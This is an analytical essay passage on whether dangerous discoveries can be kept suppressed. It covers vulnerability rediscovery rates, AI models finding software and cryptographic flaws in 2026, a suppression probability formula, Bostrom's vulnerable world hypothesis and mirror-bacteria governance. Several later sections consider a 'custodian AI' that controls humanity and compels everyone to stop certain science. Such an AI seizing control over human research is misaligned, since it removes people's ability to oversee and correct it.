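Biological techniques depend partly on written information and partly on laboratory skill. The genetic sequence of a virus is text and can be preserved as well as a theorem can. The skill needed to use it can still fade, but less so as videos, AI models and automated equipment take over parts of the work. If a robot could carry out the whole procedure from a file, an enforcer would have to find every copy of that file to suppress the technique.

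## Does AI shorten the time before a withheld finding is found again?

GCHQ kept public-key cryptography to itself for about six years, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for at least fourteen. Back then, only trained people with limited time could rediscover such findings. AI can now do some of the searching. Software security is a good place to check whether AI speeds up rediscovery, because researchers there were counting rediscoveries years before AI could help.

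### Flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider misuse it. Intelligence agencies find vulnerabilities and keep some of them secret to use for spying. The risk is that somebody else finds the same flaw and uses it against the agency's own country. Two teams measured this risk in 2017 and got quite different answers.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined serious flaws reported in four pieces of software, including the browsers Chrome and Firefox, and counted how often a second, unconnected party reported the same flaw before it became public. This happened for 195 of 1,798 flaws in Chrome (10.8%), 77 of 352 in the Android operating system (21.9%), and 12.7% of flaws overall. The first version of the study, which Schneier announced that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had put the rate at 15–20%. The team then removed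 some Chrome duplicates that turned out to be repeat reports from one person or from Google's automatic testing program.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, used a private collection of more than 200 flaws that the software's makers had not known about. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.76% of such flaws each year. At that rate, 55% would still be secret after ten years, compared with 26% at the 12.7% rate.

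The difference is even larger over short periods. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome came within a month of the first report, so at least 6% of the flaws were found again in that time. Ablon and Bogart's figure for 90 days is below 1%.

The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws in Chrome often search the same new code with the same tools, so they tend to find the same flaws at about the same time, as rival teams do with protein structures. Herr and colleagues deliberately counted rediscoveries made with a shared tool, because an attacker could use that tool too. A flaw that someone has chosen to stockpile is probably harder to find. The two studies also missed different rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could not detect one that came after a flaw was public, while Ablon and Bogart could detect one only after an outsider published it.

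The RAND estimate is more relevant to someone keeping a secret, but it is less precise than it looks. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a quarter of the flaws became public within a year and a half, but a steady rate of 5.76% a year would have exposed less than a tenth of them by then. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, as a rival spy agency would.

A leak of NSA hacking tools gave outsiders a rare look at a real stockpile. Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against concluding much from that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

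*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard each flaw in Chromium and Firefox was to find. It concludes that finding and fixing flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. This suggests that the easy flaws can run out and that the remaining ones would then be rediscovered less often, at least until someone develops a better way of searching.

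### What happens when AI does the searching

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether AI could find a flaw he had already found by hand in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. OpenAI's o3 model examined the relevant code 100 times and found the flaw eight times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it three times, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. When Heelan gave o3 far more code, it found the flaw only once in 100 runs, but it also found a similar flaw he had not known about.

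An 8% chance of success is poor for a person who needs a month for each attempt, but a computer can make many attempts. Thirty attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time. Even at 1%, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time. AI that is cheap to run therefore has the same effect as extra researchers in Price and Simonton's chance model.

Heelan knew where the flaw was and chose the code accordingly, which made the search much easier. The runs also produced several false alarms for each success, and someone who didn't know the answer would have had to check them all.

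Two months later, Google announced that its flaw-finding AI, Big Sleep, had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about. This is a case of AI rediscovering a secret, but Big Sleep had help because Google had seen signs that somebody was preparing to use a flaw in SQLite.

Models have become much better since then. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. The 2017 rates are therefore probably much too low for today, but a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate a new yearly rate. Defenders have the same tools and can fix what they find, although Anthropic says people already struggle to keep up with the flaws models report.

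### The cryptography findings of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the mathematics of two cryptographic algorithms, rather than programming mistakes. The algorithms were HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages that is meant to resist quantum computers, and a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers in the world. Neither result affected any system in use.

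The cryptographic scheme HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mathematicians had already shown that a certain feature would weaken it, if anyone could find that feature. Claude found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, working mostly alone under a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Most of the preconditions for the discovery had therefore already been published, but no one had searched thoroughly enough.

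Both results came from a company looking for successes to report, so the price of one success does not give the average cost of a search. Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Claude took about a week to find the AES result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

Claude's first attempts on AES failed partly because it kept concluding that the task was hopeless. A researcher had to tell it that models tend to give up on such problems because they think them impossible. Disbelief similarly delayed the development of the maser, but Claude needed only a few messages to get past it.

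Anthropic had given the US government advance copies of the results, and ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people relied on. Soon afterwards, in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models "separately found" weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article by VandeHei (2026) for the news site Axios. VandeHei reports that both companies told the government and that the findings stayed secret for months.

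The NSA then asked the companies to stop, according to a New York Times account summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

Outsiders had begun to suspect that laboratories were hiding results. On 28 November Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, observed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the fields in which AI had recently helped to prove theorems. Cook thought this was some evidence of hidden results. Flerov had drawn a similar inference from missing physics papers in 1942. But Cook also saw reason for doubt, because breaking a code takes a new idea, not just a proof of a theorem that everyone already believes.

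On 2 December the NSA (2026) confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. The agency and two other government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The government did not name the affected systems. Two days later, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy, as far as Soghoian understood.

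Anthropic and OpenAI issued their own statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that the weaknesses had always existed, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They did not mention a pause.

Reports the next day differed on which laboratories had paused. VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. A Reuters report, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. Its two anonymous sources said Google paused in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October.

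### Was it a multiple?

VandeHei reported that the two companies had "independently discovered" weaknesses, but the companies have not said whether they found the same ones or when each made its discovery. The wording is a natural paraphrase of "separately found", but readers could easily take it to mean that both found the same thing.

If the two groups found the same weaknesses, this is an important case of multiple discovery, because they reached a dangerous result within months of each other while both were keeping it secret. GCHQ's lead, by comparison, lasted years. If the weaknesses are different, each may have been found by just one group so far, and the episode shows only that AI can find such weaknesses.

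Even a match would not prove complete independence. Anthropic announced in July that a model could find weaknesses in respected ciphers, so if OpenAI made its discovery after that, its researchers already had good reason to think such a search would succeed.

### Does slowing research keep the secret?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that AI does not shorten the time before a withheld finding is found again. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a threat to systems in use, but she opposes limiting the research itself. Mathematics does not stay inside national borders or a handful of laboratories, so holding back legitimate researchers leaves adversaries free to make similar discoveries. It also stops defenders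 from testing their systems, and cryptographers come to trust a cipher when attempts to break it fail. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a stake would agree with her.

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. The rules the agency was considering included security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

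The argument for restricting access requires the secret to last only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems, so even a short delay would be worth having. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. Even if there were a 50% chance each year that someone hostile would find the same weakness, a much higher rate than the historical cases suggest, the secret would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting the seven months from December to the end of June.

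For anyone who needs five years to switch, the chance falls to 3%. The NSA warns that some devices have built-in cryptography that may be difficult or impossible to update. It also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and replacing a system does not protect messages already copied.

A pause can also reduce the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, in which case American research would speed up the discovery that officials wanted to delay. Goldwasser's argument concerns rivals who make the discovery themselves, so it does not really address this fear.

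But the government could not get people to replace their cryptography without giving them a reason. Every rival learned from the warning that AI had found something, and could narrow the search because the companies had said post-quantum standards were safe. IBM had once been able to protect a cipher without revealing the danger because it built in the defense before anyone used the cipher, but these vulnerable systems were already in wide use.

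### When rivals share the same tools

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows how hard it has become to establish that a discovery was independent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

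Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI denies seeing it. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the speeds can become infinite even without an outside force.

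Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's denial could both be partly right. Someone at OpenAI might have heard that an approach was promising without seeing any of the mathematics. A hint like that can save a rival a lot of time, as it seems to have done in France's development of the hydrogen bomb.

Historians could use dated manuscripts and Leibniz's notes on Newton's papers to judge whether he worked independently. The equivalent evidence today would include an AI company's records of what its customers typed and what its models were trained on. Outsiders cannot normally inspect those records, and the company has an interest in whether a rediscovery is judged independent. A more immediate worry for anyone trying to keep a finding secret is that researchers may have to reveal part of it to use somebody else's AI.

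### The three-month gap

Restrictions at the leading companies can delay a discovery only if rivals lack equally good models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

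The three-month gap measures how quickly developers catch up in general ability, which they do partly by copying, so a discovery made by a leading model won't necessarily recur in three months. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers, read its rivals' papers, or hire their staff. If a company published nothing and let nobody use its model, rivals would have less to copy and might take longer to catch up.

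Raschka's comparison also leaves out the models that matter most here, because it covers only public models, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with unreleased ones. Even when a rival has an equally capable model, someone still has to use it on the right problem and pay for the search.

So three months is a rough estimate of how soon other people might have a tool like today's best public models, but it is a poor estimate of how soon they would repeat a particular discovery. Once they had such a tool, the leading companies' safeguards would do little to stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI can make their own models refuse to help with attacks on widely used cryptography, but they can't control a model running on somebody else's computer.

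### Do different models have the same ideas?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may tend to find the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave many language models requests with no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the responses were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

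Models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

Neither study tested scientific discovery, and results about metaphors may not carry over to theorems. But if the same tendency holds in research, it would make a dangerous idea less likely to be found at all, and more likely to be found by others once one laboratory has it. Suppose ten laboratories use AI models, and each has a 10% chance of finding the idea. If their chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one finds it, and if a particular laboratory does, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. If the models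 are so alike that the laboratories all succeed or fail together, the chance that anyone finds the idea is only 10%, but if one laboratory finds it, they all do.

A company that wants to keep a finding secret is therefore better off if its rivals' models tend to produce different ideas from its own. An enforcer worried about ideas that nobody has had yet would prefer the models to be similar, since the others would then be more likely to miss an idea that one of them missed.

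### Can a model reach a discovery it has never read?

In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. His team had spent years working out that the DNA borrows tails from a variety of viruses, but had not yet published this answer. Within two days the AI had proposed the same explanation and ranked it first.

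The AI had help with what looks like an almost immediate rediscovery of a withheld finding. New Scientist later reported that the system had the team's 2023 paper to work from, which already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. Penadés also knew which question to ask. The AI produced only a hypothesis, while the team had done the experiments that showed it was right. The case is fair evidence that withholding the last step gives weak protection when the earlier steps are published.

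A stricter test would use a model trained only on text written before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training one on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If several such models did, that would be much better evidence than any list of multiples, because the experimenters could rerun the search many times and count the failures.

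Historians and economists have built small models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which learned only from texts up to 1913. They made them to study how people of the time thought. If the 1913 model failed to find general relativity, that would reveal little about what a stronger model could do. The surviving text from before 1913 is a small fraction of what the leading models learn from, so it is hard to make a strong model that knows nothing from after that date. Adding modern text on other subjects would risk exposing the model to general relativity.

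Success would also be hard to interpret, because whoever runs the test already knows that gravity is the right thing to ask about and that a better theory exists. In 1911 hardly anyone apart from Einstein was looking for a better theory of gravity.

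## Why would suppression have to continue instead of being done once?

If a government or an AI destroyed every record of a dangerous idea in a single campaign, other people could still rediscover it. A short formula gives the probability that nobody does, and the amount of enforcement needed to raise that probability.

### The formula

Let *λ* be the rediscovery rate, the average number of times a year that somebody would independently find the idea if nobody interfered. When *λ* is low, it is almost the same as the chance of a rediscovery in a given year. Let *c* be the coverage, as a fraction, and *T* the number of years the idea has to stay missing.

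Over *T* years there would be *λT* rediscoveries on average. The enforcer stops a share *c* of them, so an average of *λ*(1 − *c*)*T* get through. If they happen independently of one another, their number follows the same Poisson distribution that Price and Simonton used for multiples. The chance that none gets through is then

*S* = exp(−*λ*(1 − *c*)*T*)

where exp means "*e* raised to the power of", and *S* is the chance that the idea is still unfound after *T* years.

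Suppose that *λ* is 0.10, roughly the yearly chance that Clancy used to illustrate important ideas. If the enforcer burns every copy and then does nothing, *c* is zero. Out of 100 such ideas, about half would be rediscovered within about seven years, and probably all but one or two within fifty.

Suppose the enforcer wants a 99% chance of keeping one idea missing for 1,000 years, a period in which people would otherwise find it about 100 times. The average number of rediscoveries that get through can be no more than 0.01, so the enforcer can miss only one in 10,000 and must stop 99.99% of them. To have the same 99% chance of keeping 100 such ideas missing, the enforcer faces about 10,000 rediscoveries and can miss only one in a million, so it must stop 99.9999% of them.

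| Coverage | Years until the odds are even for one idea | Chance that one idea lasts 1,000 years | Chance that 100 ideas all last 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | almost zero | almost zero |
| 90% | 69 | less than 0.01% | almost zero |
| 99% | 693 | 37% | almost zero |
| 99.9% | about 6,900 | 90% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.99% | about 69,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 99.9999% | about 6.9 million | 99.99% | 99% |

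If an enforcer catches a fixed share of rediscoveries below 100%, its chance of keeping the idea suppressed falls toward zero over time. An enforcer that wanted to suppress the idea forever would have to keep getting better. For example, it could miss one rediscovery in 2,000 during the first century and then halve that share every century. The expected total number of misses would then be 0.01, so the idea would have a 99% chance of never coming back.

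Watching 99.99% of scientists might not achieve 99.99% coverage, because people who wanted to work on forbidden subjects would try to join the unwatched few. But the figure for 100 ideas is a little too strict if one unwatched group would tend to find several of them together, because the failures would then cluster.

### Does the rate stay the same?

The available rates of rediscovery come from free and competitive science, where people gain money and reputation by being first. Under a ban they would gain neither, so the rate might be much lower. If it fell to 0.01 a year, coverage of 99.9% would give the suppression of one idea a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

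Better tools would raise the rate of rediscovery. If it started at 0.10 a year and doubled every century, people would find the idea about 10,000 times in 1,000 years instead of 100, and the enforcer would need 99.9999% coverage for that idea alone. The enforcer could prevent this by stopping the tools from improving, but it would then be suppressing far more than one idea.

Nobody knows the rediscovery rate for a particular idea in advance. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy, with a rate of 0.10 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.001. Without enforcement, an easy idea has a 0.7% chance of staying missing for fifty years, and a hard one has a 95% chance. So if nobody has found the idea after fifty years, it is almost certainly hard, and the risk of its return has dropped from about 5% a year to less than 0.2%. Ideas that stay missing for centuries in a free society are probably hard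 to rediscover, so there is less reason to worry about their return.

An enforcer with 99.99% coverage can't conclude that an idea is hard to rediscover just because it is still missing, since an easy idea would almost certainly be missing too. The enforcer would have to count the attempts it stopped. An easy idea should produce about five attempts in fifty years, so a count of zero would be reassuring. But it could also mean that the ban had scared people away from the subject, and they might return once the ban ended.

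The chance that an idea is hard to discover also doesn't help much at the start. In this example, it lowers the coverage needed for 1,000 years only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

### Three starting points

The formula covers rediscovery alone. How much else an enforcer has to do depends on who already has the idea.

If nobody has ever discovered a piece of knowledge, there are no copies to burn and no experts to watch. Other people also don't know that the discovery is possible, which keeps the rate of independent discovery down. But the enforcer has to know what to look for, and Roosevelt's panel of experts showed how badly people do at that. An AI that could work out the science before everyone else might do better.

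If a few people know the idea, they can leak it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a world in which atomic explosions turned out to be easy. In this scenario, Leo Szilard realizes in the 1930s that anyone could cause one with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He cannot persuade many physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and every explanation spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly, and a few of them tell their friends to show that they know.

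Leaks add a second term to the formula. If *n* people know the idea and each leaks it at a rate of *μ* per year, the chance that it stays secret is

exp(−[*λ*(1 − *c*) + *nμ*]*T*)

If ten people know the idea and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, it will leak as fast as free science would rediscover it, even if the enforcer stops every rediscoverer. If all ten lived another forty years, there would be about a 2% chance that none of them revealed it. But the risk from these ten people ends when they die, as long as they have told nobody.

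If the idea is already in books and memories, the enforcer has to reach nearly everyone before rediscovery becomes the main concern. Suppose there are 100,000 copies and each has a 99.99% chance of being destroyed. Ten copies survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, each copy's chance of surviving would have to be about one in ten million. Even if every copy were destroyed, people would still remember that the idea had worked.

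In Bostrom's story, the survivors of a ruined civilization pass down the secret of making the bomb until people can again make glass and generate electricity. Bostrom adds that if they forgot it, they would rediscover it when they resumed nuclear physics. That is more plausible for the imaginary bomb, which is easy to make, than for a real one, which requires skills that documents don't preserve.

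### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

The formula doesn't guarantee that an idea will return, because its rate might be zero or fall toward zero. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposes a stronger claim, the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

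The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular ideas, so blocking one way of making a weapon would achieve little if there were another. Bostrom expects people to develop even neglected capabilities, either by an indirect route or because general progress eventually makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In the formula, their rediscovery rate keeps rising.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued. A permanent ban on one technology would aim at this second outcome. The conjecture assumes that no such ban succeeds, so it can't be used to prove that one must fail. It also sets no dates, so even if it is true, suppression could last for thousands of years.

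The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what happens if one of these capabilities is ruinous. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black one would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. Because "we cannot un-invent," people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15%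 of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people could rediscover a censored idea. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom thinks success would itself be a catastrophe. A better option is to give up a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. But Bostrom thinks general protection would require much stronger global governance and police who could intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction.

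In one of Bostrom's illustrations, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and refers anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

This kind of policing would allow people to know how to build a weapon and stop them only when they tried. Rediscovery would then matter much less, but the police would have more attempts to stop. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would attempt mass destruction whatever the penalty. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried once in fifty years, the police would face 160 attempts a year, while a censor would face one rediscovery every ten years at a rate of 0.10 per year. Either approach would have to continue indefinitely. Suppressing the knowledge would leave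 far fewer events to stop, but someone thinking about physics is much harder to spot than someone building a bomb.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that people should voluntarily limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this relinquishment, and wanted it applied to genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). All three might produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could do enormous damage.

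Joy's model for relinquishment was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before most countries agreed to ban them in a 1972 treaty. The model is worrying because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built a huge weapons program. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) points out that the ban still has no independent inspection body to verify it, though it now covers 189 countries. Joy expected verification to be hard, especially for technologies with commercial uses, and wanted it on an unprecedented scale. So even if countries gave up a technology voluntarily, somebody would need to keep checking that they had.

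The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but disagreed with his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argues that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people. Nanotechnology in particular has no central project to shut down, because it is emerging from many separate projects that are making parts smaller. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

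A broad ban might still reduce the number of rediscoveries, since most scientists obey the law, but Kurzweil argues that the enforcer would have more trouble seeing those that remained. If a ban cut the rate of rediscovery by nine tenths but also cut the share the enforcer detected from 99% to 90%, just as many rediscoveries would go undetected as before.

Kurzweil's narrower rule would be easier to accept and enforce, but it would allow nearly all the work leading up to a self-copying machine, so the last step would get easier every year.

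Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, objected that Joy left society out of his argument. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Consumer boycotts had recently had a similar effect on genetically modified food.

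These examples show that people can slow a technology without a world police force. But the protesters slowed only the use of reactors, and engineers still knew how to build them. That would satisfy someone who objects to power plants, but not a custodian AI that feared what a few people might do with the knowledge.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to give up. In remarks excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge technologies that don't exist yet. He also doubted that faster chips would make machines smarter, and that doubt now illustrates well how hard such judgments are. His objection is strongest against bans on broad fields with many uses, and weaker where an invention would have one obvious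 and terrible effect.

### When one act might be enough

Suppression would not have to continue if somebody could destroy a precondition permanently, but whether it stays destroyed depends on all future technology. For years, destroying the last known samples of the smallpox virus, which two laboratories hold, might have prevented anyone from ever obtaining it again. But scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from manufactured pieces of DNA.

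Common materials are no easier to remove. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, glass would still be lying all over the countryside after a government banned it. Ending all scientific research would be the surest way to prevent a discovery, but if people survived, someone would still have to stop them from starting it again.

A defense can also make suppression unnecessary, because it no longer matters who finds the idea. IBM built such a defense for one cipher, DES, by designing it to resist differential cryptanalysis. If a defense is being developed, secrecy needs to last only until it is ready. At a rediscovery rate of 0.10 per year, a 99% chance of keeping an idea missing requires 98% coverage for five years, compared with 99.99% for 1,000 years.

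Some defenses also need continual work. Kurzweil was encouraged by computer viruses, because the "immune system" of protective software had kept their damage to less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers. That system works only because people keep updating it. Relying on such a defense instead of endless suppression still requires endless repair, although most people would much prefer the repair.

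Some dangers may also have no adequate defense. Joy feared that a nanotechnological immune system could itself attack the living world. Bostrom allows that attackers might keep the advantage even when technology has advanced as far as it can. If a custodian AI became so secure that nothing humans discovered could threaten it, it would have no reason to suppress their science for its own protection.

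Finally, someone could build an enforcer that runs by itself. The builder would act only once, but the enforcer would have to keep watching, so suppression would still be continuous. If the enforcer ever stopped while the preconditions were still in place, an idea with a rate of 0.10 would again have even odds of returning within seven years. An AI enforcer might also fail or change its aims. For a 99% chance of running for 1,000 years, its yearly risk of permanent failure could be no more than about one in 100,000.

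### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria before anyone is able to make them. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. For example, its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognize other organisms partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

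In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger and asked governments, funders and companies to help prevent it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy institute, leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, including several who had been trying to do so. Their change of mind matters even if other people could take their place, because it can delay the discovery. If ten equally capable groups together have a discovery rate of 0.10 per year, the average wait is ten years. If one group drops out, the average wait rises to about eleven years.

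The idea of a mirror bacterium is already public, so secrecy can't help. The campaign has made it better known, which carries some risk. Bostrom notes that a dispute over whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. This case mixes two starting points, because the goal is known but nobody has found out how to make a mirror bacterium.

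It is also not yet possible to make mirror bacteria. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that making them would take another ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. Their absence in 2026 is therefore no evidence that the campaign works.

The cost of making mirror life usefully limits who can attempt it, but that limit may not last. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 assessment by the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which found that the ability to make mirror life is growing. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. The board warned that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people might attempt it.

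Campaigners have to decide where in this sequence to stop. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (complete sets of genes and proteins) could be key steps toward a mirror organism. Yet WHO wants research on useful mirror molecules to continue and would draw the line at organisms that reproduce, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026). This resembles Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and has the same weakness, which is that each permitted step makes the forbidden one easier.

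Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. In the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. A moratorium would hurt Zhu's own field, but the cost and time estimates support the claim that mirror organisms are a long way off. Those estimates don't settle when research should stop. A ban is easiest to agree on while nobody has invested much in the technology, but evidence that it is needed may arrive only after people have invested heavily.

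Scientists also disagree about how much the world would lose by not making mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment sees little potential benefit in them, unlike nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) describes hopes for more stable medicines and long-term data storage. If mirror molecules made without living cells can provide most of these benefits, few people will have a good reason to make the bacteria. But a few people might be enough to cause lasting harm, because a mirror bacterium that spread in the wild could be impossible to recall.

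Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who helped write the original report, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Even a small risk at each laboratory would add up. If twenty laboratories could one day make mirror bacteria, and each had a 1% chance per year of going ahead anyway, the chance that at least one had done so would reach 50% after three and a half years. AAI also quotes a complaint that the report included too little about how the immune system might respond and about existing drugs. If either offered good protection, the world might not need such complete agreement.

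By late 2026 the campaign against mirror life had produced much agreement but little enforcement. Nearly 100 experts signed an appeal at a meeting in February 2025, according to ECOticias. They said that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks", as quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. This exception is reasonable, but it leaves the question open, and somebody will have to judge the evidence.

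UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist quotes biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

Any lasting ban would also need a way to catch people who broke it. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A test that inspectors could use in laboratories would help them catch more violations. Detecting mirror bacteria only after they had spread through soil or water would probably be too late to enforce the ban, though it might still give people time to prepare.

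## How much would an AI have to restrict to keep dangerous science suppressed?

Campaigners against mirror life can only persuade scientists, but a custodian AI could compel everyone, so it would have to decide how much to forbid. People could keep almost all of their science if the AI only stopped them from building a few kinds of machine, but very little if it tried to keep them from every idea that might lead to such a machine.

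### Would an AI in control fear human science?

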